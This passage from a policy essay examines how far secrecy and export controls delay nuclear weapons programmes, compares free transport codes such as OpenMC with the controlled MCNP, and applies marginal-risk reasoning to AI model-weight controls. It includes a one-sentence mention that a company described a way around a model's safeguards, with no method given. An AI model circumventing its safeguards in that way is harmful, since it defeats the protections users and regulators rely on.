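Hymans divides the 17 projects he studied into those that began before 1970 and those that began later. All seven of the earlier projects succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten later ones, only three had succeeded when he published his book in 2012, and those took about 17 years on average. He left Iran's outcome open.

The evidence for a fall in the success rate is stronger than the evidence for a rise in the average time. If chance alone had determined which ten of the 17 projects succeeded, the probability that all seven early ones would be among them is less than 1 per cent. The later average is based on only three countries, and their times varied widely. South Africa took 5 years, Pakistan 18 and North Korea 29. Without North Korea, the average would be under 12 years.

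Many experts had expected the opposite. Hymans quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who predicted in 1976 that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to produce a bomb. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, veterans of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that any well-industrialised country with enough money and determination could do it in less than three years, although the fastest project on Hymans's list, the American one, took three.

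Explicit knowledge about weapons grew throughout this period. Livermore's newcomers produced their design from open sources in the 1960s, and Morland published the basic idea of the hydrogen bomb in 1979. Hymans writes in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that most of the scientific secrets of the first projects came out long ago. Later programmes had more of this knowledge than earlier ones, so a shortage of it cannot be the main reason they did worse.

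Secrecy might still have slowed nuclear programmes. If published information saved each later programme two years while other problems added twelve, the average duration would still rise by ten years, which is the increase Hymans found. The trend is also weaker evidence about codes than about design knowledge in general, because governments kept their design codes classified while much other design knowledge spread.

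### What Hymans blames instead

Hymans attributes only a small part of the slowdown to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. Inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, but projects were already slowing down in the 1970s. A lack of money does not explain the slowdown either. Iraq spent about a billion dollars and failed, and the countries whose projects failed had started with a higher average income per person than those that succeeded.

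He blames management. Most early projects were in countries whose institutions protected technical staff from political interference, while most later ones were in countries where a ruler could easily overrule the engineers and promote flatterers. The more such rulers wanted the bomb, the more they were likely to interfere.

China seems to contradict this, since it tested a bomb under Mao after nine years, three years ahead of its target. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and called himself a servant of the experts. Hymans argues that under a merely competent manager, China would not have had the bomb before the Cultural Revolution began, and its scientists would have ended up on pig farms. This is plausible, but historians usually judge a project's management after they know how the project turned out, which makes it easy to credit a success to a brilliant manager.

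Hymans also argues against secrecy itself. He points out that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 failed to stop nuclear knowledge from spreading, and he calls the idea that similar restrictions could prevent proliferation today "preposterous". But the purpose of secrecy is to gain time, and we can't tell from the Act's failure how much sooner the knowledge would have spread without it.

His other argument is that openness can slow a weapons programme by drawing its scientists away from weapons work. In 1974 Yugoslavia's president, Josip Broz Tito, ordered his scientists to produce a bomb, but they never did. Since the early 1950s, many of them had trained in North American and European laboratories, where they learned that most leading scientists disliked weapons work and that they could have better careers abroad. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers left the country. The physicist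 Ivan Supek, who had Western friends, became a prominent campaigner against nuclear weapons.

If Hymans's argument is right, a government that shuts out foreign scientists may make them more available to their own countries' weapons programmes. But scientists can get the training and colleagues they need for a career abroad without seeing a classified code. The argument is therefore a good reason to be careful about restricting students and unclassified software, but it has little bearing on design codes.

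### Studies of who gets the bomb

Other researchers have used regression to look for factors that make a country more likely to seek or get nuclear weapons. Regression estimates how strongly an outcome is associated with one factor while holding other factors constant.

Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, describe the data for a study they published the following year. For each country and year, they recorded whether the country had a weapons programme and whether it had weapons. They measured its ability to build a bomb by giving it one point for each of seven resources, including uranium deposits, electricity, and specialists in electronics and explosives. They also used the passage of time to represent the spread of nuclear knowledge. They found that security threats and technical capability both made a country more likely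 to start a programme.

These measures are too coarse to show much about weapons design. A country gets its point for metallurgy if it produces crude steel or aluminium, and the seven resources include neither computers nor codes. A measure based on time has the same value for every country in a given year, so it cannot distinguish a country that obtained a secret report from one that did not. It also cannot separate the spread of knowledge from other changes over the same decades.

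*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) comes closer to the question of codes because it studies what countries received from abroad. It defines "sensitive nuclear assistance" as help with designing and building weapons, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with plants that could make such material. The data covers 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. Nine of them got the bomb, and three of these (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance.

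Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country without the bomb will get it in a given year. Assistance raised that chance by 711 per cent, to about eight times the chance without assistance. Among the 18 countries with a weapons programme, the increase was 338 per cent. Because suppliers do not choose recipients at random, he also matched assisted countries with unassisted ones of similar wealth and security, and found an even larger effect. The finding held when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan from the data one at a time.

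These effects are large but imprecisely estimated. For the 18 countries with programmes, Kroenig's standard error implies a 95 per cent range of about 1.1 to 17 times the chance without assistance.

His results also cannot show what design information contributed. All 12 recipients on his list got help with reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel. He firmly lists only three of them, Israel, Pakistan and Libya, as also receiving a weapon design. Since no country received a design alone, no statistical method could separate the effect of the design from that of the help with reprocessing. The coding can also miss help with design. Kroenig records none for China, although Soviet weapons scientists lectured there on a fission bomb.

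Domestic industry was associated with a much larger increase in the chance of acquiring nuclear weapons than foreign help was. In the same model, countries that made their own steel and could generate large amounts of electricity were about 30 times as likely to acquire them as countries that did not meet both conditions. This fits the case histories, in which the plants for producing fissile material usually took longest.

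### Does help make a programme faster?

A country can have a better chance of getting the bomb without getting it sooner. The table groups Kroenig's nine successful countries by whether they received assistance and adds the programme lengths from Hymans's chart.

| Group | Years from start to bomb | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Received sensitive assistance | China 9, Israel 15, Pakistan 18 | 14 years |
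| Received none | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, South Africa 5, Britain 6, France 6, India 10 | Under 6 years |

The assisted countries took more than twice as long as the unassisted ones. This is consistent with Kroenig's model, which also compares assisted countries with the many that never got the bomb. A country that would have failed without assistance could succeed with it, but might still be slow. The table also doesn't prove that help causes delay, because countries that need help would often have struggled anyway. In addition, the table counts the Soviet Union as unassisted, although the Soviets had a stolen description of the American bomb.

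Alexander Montgomery argues in *Stop Helping Me* (2013) that foreign assistance can slow a programme down. In 2005 he had argued that countries without deep experience of weapons production would struggle even with such help. Hymans agrees that seeking foreign help as a shortcut can undermine a badly run project, and cites Iraq's dependence on unreliable and exploitative suppliers. A foreign code could do similar harm if inexperienced designers trusted it for a weapon it did not fit. But Montgomery has the same few countries to study as Kroenig, and it is just as hard for him to know how they would have done without help.

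In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), Lisa Koch studies suppliers' refusals and argues that controls on nuclear supplies can delay a programme even if they do not stop it. R. Scott Kemp is more doubtful. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he considers the focus on supply controls a failure and thinks policymakers rely too heavily on restricting access to sensitive technology.

Both could be partly right, since a country may eventually succeed and still lose years. Small teams in several countries built centrifuges without much help, which supports Kemp, while Iraq lost time because it could not make precise parts at home, which supports Koch. But both arguments are mainly about the equipment for making fissile material, so we could learn little about the value of keeping codes secret from a delay that Koch attributes to controls.

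Researchers have not even settled the effects of civil nuclear cooperation, for which they have far more data. *Spreading Temptation* (2009), which used more than 2,000 agreements between pairs of countries, reports that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. *Supply to Deny* argues in reply that such findings draw attention away from how nuclear supply has supported efforts against proliferation. A review of the field, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, concludes that we still lack robust knowledge of how civil nuclear power affects the spread of weapons.

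Mark Bell compared the standard explanations in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), partly by testing how well they predicted cases left out when the models were fitted. They predicted poorly, and he concluded that they do not strongly explain which countries sought or got the bomb. This makes delay hard to measure. To say that secrecy delayed a country's bomb by two years, a researcher must first estimate when the country would have had it without secrecy, and a model that predicts poorly cannot provide that date.

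### Why none of these studies isolates codes

None of these studies includes a variable for access to design codes, and adding one would not help, because no country is known to have had another country's classified design codes before its first bomb. Statistics can estimate the effect of codes only if some countries had them and others did not.

Access to unclassified codes did vary, but nobody has a full list of who had which, and GAO traced the buyers of only five.

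Researchers also disagree about when programmes began. Six of the ten successful projects on Hymans's list have a different starting year in Jo and Gartzke's data. The table shows those six and Iraq.

| Country | Start according to Hymans | Start according to Jo and Gartzke | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1943 | 2 years |
| Britain | 1946 | 1941 | 5 years |
| China | 1955 | 1956 | 1 year |
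| Israel | 1958 | 1955 | 3 years |
| South Africa | 1974 | 1971 | 3 years |
| North Korea | 1980 | 1982 | 2 years |
| Iraq | 1982 | 1973 | 9 years |

Some of these gaps come from different definitions. Jo and Gartzke date Britain's programme from the wartime project that later joined the American one, while Hymans dates it from the separate national effort after the war. For secretive countries, Jo and Gartzke use the year nuclear activity noticeably increased, so they date Iraq's programme from its negotiations to buy French reactors.

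End dates are just as uncertain. Hymans's 15 years for Israel imply a first weapon in about 1973, whereas Jo and Gartzke count Israel as a nuclear state from 1966. For Pakistan, Kroenig gives 1990 and Jo and Gartzke give 1987. India's project ends in 1974 if its first explosion counts, but Jo and Gartzke use 1988, when India had weapon components ready for quick assembly. A one-year delay could therefore appear or disappear depending on which list a researcher uses.

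Governments also tended to introduce controls together. In the mid-1970s, around the time American sanctions took effect, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. In a review published by ISSF, an online forum on international security, MacDonald notes that the effects of American policy are hard to separate from those of such simultaneous changes. If a programme slowed after 1975, either measure could be responsible. Secrecy about codes was already in force, so it is unlikely to explain a sudden change.

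Finally, a list of programmes leaves out the countries that never began one. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that in 1963 the US Defense Department predicted eight more nuclear powers, for a total of twelve. Today there are nine. The Department thought that cost, a lack of military need, legal restrictions and moral pressure, among other things, might hold countries back. Knox and Squassoni do not list secrecy among these reasons, though it could have added to the cost by forcing each country to do its own design work.

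Researchers disagree even about which countries had nuclear weapons programmes. Hymans thinks Sweden and Taiwan only explored the idea of a bomb and leaves them out, while Jo and Gartzke include both.

### Ten programmes and one year

Suppose that researchers solved all these problems. They have ten successful programmes with reliable dates, five of which had foreign design codes and five of which did not. Suppose also that programme lengths within each group have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 4 years. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

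4 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 2.5 years.

For samples this small, the 95 per cent margin is about 2.3 times the standard error, or roughly 6 years either way. If the programmes with codes finished one year sooner on average, the result would be equally compatible with codes shortening a programme by seven years and lengthening it by five.

A spread of 4 years is low for the ten successful programmes in Hymans's chart, which took between 3 and 29 years. Their standard deviation is about 8 years, which would double the margin to about 12 years. Researchers could reduce the spread by allowing for wealth, industry or management, but they would have to estimate each effect from the same ten programmes, which would add uncertainty.

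A standard formula gives the number of programmes that each group would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect:

number in each group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)².

Detecting an effect of one year would take about 250 programmes in each group, or 500 in total, if the standard deviation is 4 years. With a standard deviation of 8 years, it would take about 2,000 in total. Hymans counts 17 nuclear weapons programmes in history, including those that failed.

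### What a missing result is worth

A lack of statistical evidence here is only very weak evidence against secrecy. In the generous version of the example, a test on ten programmes would find a significant difference about 6 or 7 per cent of the time if having the codes saved a year, and 5 per cent of the time if it saved nothing. A non-significant result is therefore almost equally likely in both cases. It would count against only a very large effect, since the test would usually detect a saving of eight years or more.

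The same reasoning could be used to defend almost any claim about a small effect, including the claim that secrecy speeds programmes up by keeping scientists at home. Although it gives us a reason to distrust the statistics, it isn't evidence that secrecy caused a delay. That evidence has to come from what designers were doing while their programmes waited.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress until 1995, faced a similar difficulty with export controls more broadly. In *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), it judged that their benefits are hard to measure. The costs are easier to see because a company knows which sale it lost, whereas nobody can identify a bomb that a country would have built sooner without the controls.

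A better dataset would record the timing of the design work separately from the rest of the programme. It would need to show when the designers began, when they had a design they were willing to build, and when enough fissile material was ready. It would also need to list which codes the designers had, whether as source code or only as an executable, when each code arrived, and whether test data came with it. It would have to include pauses that leaders ordered for political reasons, or those would look like technical delays.

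Timing only the design work would remove much of the variation, because reactor problems and hesitant ministers would no longer affect the figures. If design times had a standard deviation of only one year, about 17 programmes in each group would be enough to detect a one-year effect. That makes about 34 programmes, still twice as many as Hymans counts in total, and half of them would need to have had foreign codes.

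Researchers are therefore more likely to learn something from the records of a single programme. A laboratory's papers might show how long the same staff and managers spent on a problem before and after a foreign design code arrived. Iraq, whose programme inspectors took apart, and South Africa, which dismantled its own weapons, are promising places to look. For the countries that never began, it would be useful to find papers in which officials explained their decision at the time. If Swedish officials, for instance, had often cited the difficulty of designing a weapon without foreign help, that would be evidence of an effect that a list of programme lengths cannot show.

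## OpenMC and Geant4: what free transport codes replace and what they do not

Transport codes, which simulate how neutrons and other particles move through matter, are easier to study than classified design codes. The United States restricts Los Alamos's MCNP, but anyone can download OpenMC or Geant4. Researchers with access to MCNP can run it and a free code on the same civil problem, such as a reactor or a container of spent fuel. If the free code gives equally good answers, withholding MCNP should cause little delay today.

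### Following particles by random draws

All these codes use the Monte Carlo method, which Nicholas Metropolis and Stanislaw Ulam of Los Alamos described in a journal article in 1949. The method has been public for longer than most of the nuclear programmes in this history have existed, so restrictions on MCNP withhold only a well-tested implementation of it.

To see how the method works, suppose a radiation shield has three identical layers, each of which absorbs half the particles that reach it. For each particle, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 at the first layer. If the number is below 0.5, the layer absorbs the particle and its history ends. Otherwise the particle moves on to the next layer, and the computer draws again. The computer estimates the fraction of particles that get through the shield by dividing the number that pass all three layers by the number of histories,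 N.

The exact answer here is ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 per cent, so it is easy to see how good the estimate is. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ N),

where p is the true share that gets through.

| Histories, N | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.33 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.033 percentage points |

The error falls as one over the square root of the number of histories, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. This is why large Monte Carlo calculations need fast computers.

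You can multiply three halves together by hand, but in a real shield particles change direction, lose energy and knock other particles loose, so no simple formula gives the answer. The random draws still work as long as the program has the probability of each event, which it reads from a library of nuclear data.

Simulating more histories cannot correct a mistake in that library. If each layer really absorbs 55 per cent of the particles, only 9.1 per cent get through, but a million histories run with the wrong probability will still give an answer close to 12.5 per cent. Users therefore have to compare their results with experiments.

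### Who writes the free codes

A reactor physics group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began writing OpenMC in 2011 and released it in December 2012. Universities, laboratories and other organisations now contribute to it, according to its website. The program tracks neutrons and photons and can calculate how the composition of nuclear fuel changes over time. Its licence lets anyone use, alter and share the source code.

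OpenMC is used well beyond the university where it started. *Demonstration of OpenMC as a framework for atomic transport and plasma interaction* (2024) reports that a significant fraction of private fusion companies quickly adopted it after contributors added features for fusion research. In Belarus, Nikalaichyk (2020) tested the code on a standard problem for Russian-designed reactors because a university department planned to use it for calculations on the country's nuclear power plant.

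Geant4 came out of particle physics. An international collaboration first released it in 1998, and CERN's *Geant4* describes it as the reference simulation engine for the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the laboratory's main accelerator. It simulates many more kinds of particle than OpenMC, over a huge range of energies. Medical physicists use tools built on it to plan and study radiation treatment, and the European Space Agency uses others to estimate radiation's effects on satellites. The Geant4 licence lets anyone modify and redistribute the code if they keep the required notices.

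Geant4 is a toolkit, so its users have to describe their equipment, choose physical models and decide what to record, unless somebody has already built a suitable application. According to Geant4's documentation, customising the physics from scratch is substantially harder than choosing a ready-made set of models. A reactor engineer who cannot get MCNP would therefore probably find OpenMC easier to adopt than Geant4.

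Open publication also exempts unclassified software from the Commerce Department's export rules, as long as there are no limits on passing it on, according to Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020). The Department of Energy controls MCNP under separate rules. But in practice, no agency could recall a program that people around the world have already copied.

### How closely OpenMC matches MCNP

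Comparisons of reactor codes often use the effective multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. A reactor running steadily has a k of 1, and stored fuel has to stay safely below 1.

*Extending OpenMC Validation to Spent Fuel Canisters* (Ruiz-Pineda, Romero-Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenMC with MCNP on a copper and iron canister for burying reactor fuel. The team, based at Chile's nuclear energy commission, gave both programs the same geometry, materials and nuclear data, and ran 150 million particle histories for each case. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work with AI agents, instead checked an OpenMC model against a measurement from HTR-10, a Chinese test reactor.

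| Case | k from OpenMC | Reference value of k | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canister with spent fuel | 0.19448 | 0.19587 (MCNP) | −0.00139 |
| Canister with fresh fuel | 0.28310 | 0.28536 (MCNP) | −0.00226 |
| HTR-10 at start-up | 1.01369 | 1.01310 (measured) | +0.00059 |

The canister results differ by less than 0.8 per cent, which Ruiz-Pineda and colleagues call strong agreement. When they simulated a water leak into a canister of spent fuel, k rose to about 0.78 in both programs, with a difference of 0.56 per cent. They also cite an earlier comparison in which the two codes differed by at most 0.3 per cent.

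The canister differences are too large to be chance. With so many histories, the random error in each value of k was only about 0.00002, and the gaps are roughly 50 and 80 times that. The cause may be the team's variant of OpenMC, which is meant for time-dependent problems, or a small mismatch between the two sets of inputs. OpenMC gave the lower value in both dry cases, which is less cautious for a safety calculation. An engineer who knew about the difference could allow for it, and it is far too small to matter for a canister with a k of 0.2.

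The HTR-10 result is more impressive because it is a comparison with a real reactor rather than another program. The calculation and the measurement differ by less than twice their combined uncertainty. *GURU* also reports that OpenMC tracked measured radiation doses around a reactor across more than four orders of magnitude. *Multiphysics Modeling of SNAP 10A/2 Space Reactor with Cardinal* (2025) modelled 73 experimental arrangements of a historic space reactor and found good agreement with both an older version of MCNP and the experiments.

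OpenMC also seems fast enough to compete. *Performance Portable Monte Carlo Particle Transport on Intel, NVIDIA, and AMD GPUs* (2024) compares its speed on ordinary processors with that of MCNP and two other codes, and judges it in line with the state of the art. The comparison used one simple fuel problem and one way of tracking particles, and the paper leaves the other codes unnamed in its results to discourage readers from drawing broad conclusions from them.

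The match is less complete on more specialised problems. *Simulating scintillation detector responses with OpenMC and pyMPPost* (2026) compares OpenMC with a version of MCNP adapted for radiation detectors. The two agreed over most of the range, but for one neutron source OpenMC's result was about 40 per cent higher in two neighbouring bins, a gap of around four standard deviations. An engineer designing a detector would want to know the cause before relying on the results in those bins.

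Some features that are standard in controlled codes are also new to OpenMC. *Photonuclear Neutron Production in OpenMC* (2026) tests its calculation of how high-energy photons release neutrons from a nucleus. For light elements, the total number of neutrons was within one per cent of that from MCNPX, an extended version of MCNP, though the neutrons' directions differed slightly. But the feature existed only in an unofficial development version of OpenMC, and the researchers had yet to compare it with experiments on heavy elements such as lead.

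The same work shows that the choice of data can matter more than the choice of program. Switching to another library of photonuclear data changed OpenMC's results by up to about 14 per cent. Much of this data is public. *Serpent distribution*, a page by VTT, the Finnish research centre that develops the Serpent transport code, notes that MCNP, OpenMC and Geant4 can all read Serpent's data format. Someone who moves from a controlled code to a free one can therefore keep the same data.

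These studies are good evidence that a civil reactor engineer without MCNP has a good substitute in OpenMC. They cover only particular systems, though, so they do not prove that the two codes are equal on every problem, and researchers who hope to use a free code have a reason to test it where they expect it to do well. Only someone with access to MCNP can make such a comparison, but people without it can read the results. Ruiz-Pineda and colleagues also published their input files for one of the canister cases.

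### Other codes restrict their users

A code can be free of charge and still come with limits on who may have it or how they may use it. FLUKA, a particle transport code from CERN and Italy's nuclear physics institute, is one example. CERN offers it free for non-commercial, non-military scientific work, and users must register and accept a licence.

An older, stricter FLUKA licence barred users from changing the program's core or passing the program on, and required them to get written permission before contributing to formal comparisons with other codes. Such terms make it harder for outsiders to judge how well a program works. CERN and the Italian institute ended their joint arrangement in August 2019, and CERN's *Introduction to FLUKA* (2020) says the new distribution welcomes contributions from new partners.

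Serpent is closer to MCNP, since a government controls its export. VTT says many people wrongly believe it is open-source. Copies for other countries need a Finnish export licence, and VTT cannot supply Serpent to Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Sudan or Syria. Unlike most foreign users of MCNP, approved Serpent users receive the source code. RSICC, the American centre that distributes both codes, supplies Serpent only for research and education and prohibits military use.

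| Code | How people get it | Main limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMC | Public download | Keep the copyright notice |
| Geant4 | Public download | Keep the required notices |
| FLUKA | Registration and a licence | No military use; commercial use needs a separate licence |
| Serpent | Licence, plus Finnish export approval outside Finland | No military use of copies from RSICC; commercial use needs a separate licence |
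| MCNP | Licence, after export and nonproliferation reviews | Only the use stated in the request |

A ban on military use depends largely on users' honesty, because the developers cannot see what someone calculates on a private computer. A country-by-country ban keeps the program out of reach unless someone leaks a copy. But Belarus is on Finland's list, and its physicists can use OpenMC. Nikalaichyk's plan shows that they had an alternative, but not that the ban drove them to it.

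RSICC controls MCNP more tightly for some applicants by letting them run it on a remote server without receiving the program. Timothy Valentine of RSICC told FedScoop that staff routinely monitor the server and can track people who try to get in. He added that the programs would not work on any other system if a hacker copied them.

### What a refusal costs the user

The effect of withholding MCNP depends on what the user would do instead. Someone who has to write a new program could lose years, while someone who can download OpenMC loses only the extra time needed to learn it, convert existing models and check the results. The same reasoning appears in debates about open-weight AI models, which anyone can download.

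In the delay formula, that extra time is s. Suppose an engineer could finish a safety study for a fuel store in six months with MCNP but needs nine with OpenMC, because of the additional checks. The store itself will take two years to build, and the study can run alongside the construction work. Then

delay = max(2, 0.75) − max(2, 0.5) = 0.

The engineer has lost three months, but the store opens on the same day. Even if the study were the slowest task, the refusal would delay the project by only three months.

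OpenMC's history gives a rough idea of s for a group that cannot use an existing program. The group at MIT released the code publicly less than two years after starting work. Its members had expert supervisors, modern computers and decades of published methods, and their first version did much less than MCNP. A less experienced group would probably have taken longer. Even so, a university department can write a basic transport code, whereas hundreds of people worked for decades on the American design codes.

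MCNP is also widely distributed for a government-controlled program. RSICC has supplied more than 23,000 copies since 2010, over 27 per cent of them (more than 6,000) to foreign organisations. According to its quarterly figures, it sent out 3,029 in fiscal 2024. Each of those users had passed a review, but more copies mean more chances for one to reach someone unauthorised.

American officials have nevertheless tightened the rules. In February 2023, a decade after OpenMC's release, the Department of Energy asserted control over SCALE, the set of reactor and safety codes that RSICC distributes alongside MCNP. In its announcement, the department did not estimate what this would achieve now that engineers can use free codes for many of the same calculations.

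If OpenMC is a good substitute, the restrictions also do less harm to honest users than their critics suggest, since a student who cannot get MCNP can use OpenMC instead. The benefits and harms of the restrictions are greatest where the controlled codes are still better, as they may be for some detector problems.

### What the free codes do not replace

OpenMC and Geant4 do only the transport part of a design code's work. They also would not have replaced the two codes Pakistan bought from the US government, because those calculated mechanical stress. The availability of free transport codes is therefore a reason to question export controls on programs like MCNP, but it has little bearing on whether governments should keep their design codes classified.

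Free codes also come without nuclear test data or weapons experience. Their developers check them against reactors and laboratory experiments, but these checks cannot replace calibration against nuclear tests.

The dates also limit the argument. Geant4 appeared in 1998, fifteen years after Pakistan's first cold test. By the time MIT released OpenMC in 2012, all ten of the countries that succeeded on Hymans's list already had their first bomb. Free codes therefore cannot explain how fast any of them worked, and they are not evidence that export controls were useless in the 1980s. A country refused a transport code then had fewer alternatives. It could still write its own, because the method had been public since 1949, but it would have had slower computers and less published software to learn from.

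### Why a government might keep the controls

Even if the controls no longer cause much delay, the system around them offers things that a free download does not, including evidence that the program works for a particular job. Ruiz-Pineda and colleagues quote the International Atomic Energy Agency's advice to use only verified and validated methods to predict the safety of stored fuel. A company that wants a licence for a fuel store has to satisfy a regulator, so the evidence behind a code can matter as much as its accuracy.

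MCNP is well ahead of OpenMC in validation benchmarks. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Summary of LANL Critical Benchmark Comparison Study and Revisions* describes a library of more than 1,100 benchmark experiments that staff have modelled for MCNP. In the OpenMC forum thread *Validation database for OpenMC*, JamesLam pointed out that OpenMC's collection included only a few systems with low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel for power reactors. A contributor replied that he knew of no current effort to expand the collection significantly, although he had written a tool that converts many MCNP models for use in OpenMC.

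Users make mistakes with any code, so support matters too. In *Photon heating discrepancies with MCNP and open mc*, another forum user asked why the two programs gave values of k that differed by 0.00866 for a single fuel rod. That is several times the gap in the Chilean study, and the error could be in either input. OpenMC users can ask volunteers for help, while VTT sells support from Serpent's developers. In 2025 VTT also began a quality-assurance programme to give reactor designers and regulators more confidence in Serpent's results.

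But although support and validation are worth paying for, they don't justify withholding the program. A laboratory could publish MCNP and still test it, sell support and maintain the benchmark library. To justify the restrictions, a government needs to identify a benefit that would disappear if everyone could download the code.

One benefit of controlled distribution is a record of who asks for the codes. Applicants to RSICC must give their employer, their citizenship and a detailed account of how they will use the program, and must declare any work on fuel-cycle plants, ships or spacecraft. In a 2023 presentation, RSICC reported that the FBI and other federal investigators had used its licensing records in several investigations of its customers. It also said it had distributed over 150,000 packages "without issue", but did not explain what the investigations were about or whether any involved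 a foreign weapons programme.

The record also has a gap, because anyone who wants to avoid attention can download OpenMC instead. The people who fill in RSICC's forms are therefore mostly those with nothing to hide. Officials may still learn something from a careless applicant, or from one who needs a feature that only the controlled code has, but nobody outside the government can tell how often that happens.

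The government has to weigh this against the burden on everyone else. Between fiscal 2021 and 2023, customers without a sponsor or a waiver paid RSICC $950 for an ordinary request and $1,746 for cloud access. Under RSICC's export agreement, the Department of Energy reviews requests by researchers from countries outside the approved list for any of the centre's codes, even those not covered by the Department's own export rules. Ruiz-Pineda and colleagues cite the controls on MCNP, SCALE and Serpent as a reason people working on spent fuel need an accessible code. Each researcher who turns to OpenMC for that reason may help test and improve it, which makes the restricted codes easier to do without and leaves RSICC with a less complete record of who is doing this work.

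## Export control of AI model weights: how far the marginal-risk argument carries over

A reactor engineer who cannot get MCNP can download OpenMC, so the refusal delays the work by months at most. Critics of AI controls make the same argument about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. The critics say that restricting a model achieves little if an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can do the same things.

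### Risk compared with what?

The argument depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what already exists:

marginal risk = risk with the weights available − risk without them.

Marginal risk is the risk a new model adds to what a malicious person could already do with existing resources, such as other models, search engines, textbooks and hired experts. If a certain kind of attack has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding this year, and publishing a new model would raise that to 12 per cent, the marginal risk is 2 percentage points, even if every attacker switches to the new model.

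*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this comparison into a procedure. Analysts should name a specific threat, estimate the risk and the defences that exist without open models, and only then look for evidence of added risk. They should also consider how easily society could defend itself against that added risk, and state their assumptions. The paper found that research at the time was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, took a similar approach in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that point, and advised the government to keep collecting evidence in case that changed.

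The framework can miss cumulative risk when releases follow one another quickly. If ten models in a row each add 2 percentage points, each increase looks small, but together they raise the risk in the example from 10 to 30 per cent. An analyst can avoid this by fixing the baseline at some past date. The result then includes risk from earlier releases, which refusing one more model would not remove, so it is less useful to an official deciding about that model.

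### The controls of 2025 and 2026

The United States first put model weights under export control in January 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the Biden administration's rule covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It gave 18 close allies preferential treatment. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one. These exemptions built marginal risk into the rule, since the range of controlled models would shrink as open-weight models improved.

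The rule never had a chance to work, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it (The Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). Some accounts call this a rescission, but the control on weights formally remained in the regulations until a new rule removed it, effective 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to the company's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

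The letter is not public, so outsiders know the reasons mostly second-hand. Tech Policy Press reports that another company had alarmed officials by describing a way around Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic called the episode a narrow misunderstanding and said that other deployed models could do the same things. This marginal-risk argument is good if the other models performed as well and would have stayed available. But a government that can restrict one American company's service can restrict its competitors' services too. It cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so an open-weight model is a more durable substitute than a rival's service.

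The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026). A further letter on 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Bove, 2026). According to DW, the government acted after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively.

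The directive was new in that it applied to use of the models over the internet, whether or not anyone received the weights. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has gone to court, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's powers.

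Neither episode shows how much a control on weights delays misuse, because the government did not enforce the first control and the second stopped access for less than three weeks. There is even less direct evidence about model weights than about nuclear codes, which is one reason both sides argue from nuclear history.

The November 2026 rule concentrates on hardware instead. BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs these controls, says it wants to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions by using American chips remotely through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Chips are physical goods that someone has to manufacture and ship, so controlling them is more like guarding fissile material than keeping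 a design code secret.

### How good are the substitutes?

The case against controlling weights draws on three findings from nuclear history. A user who cannot get one design code can often find another. Even without a substitute, a user may lose no time, because some other task, usually making the fissile material, takes longer. And a design code does not give its user the skill to build the weapon it describes.

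Substitutes for closed AI models exist. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

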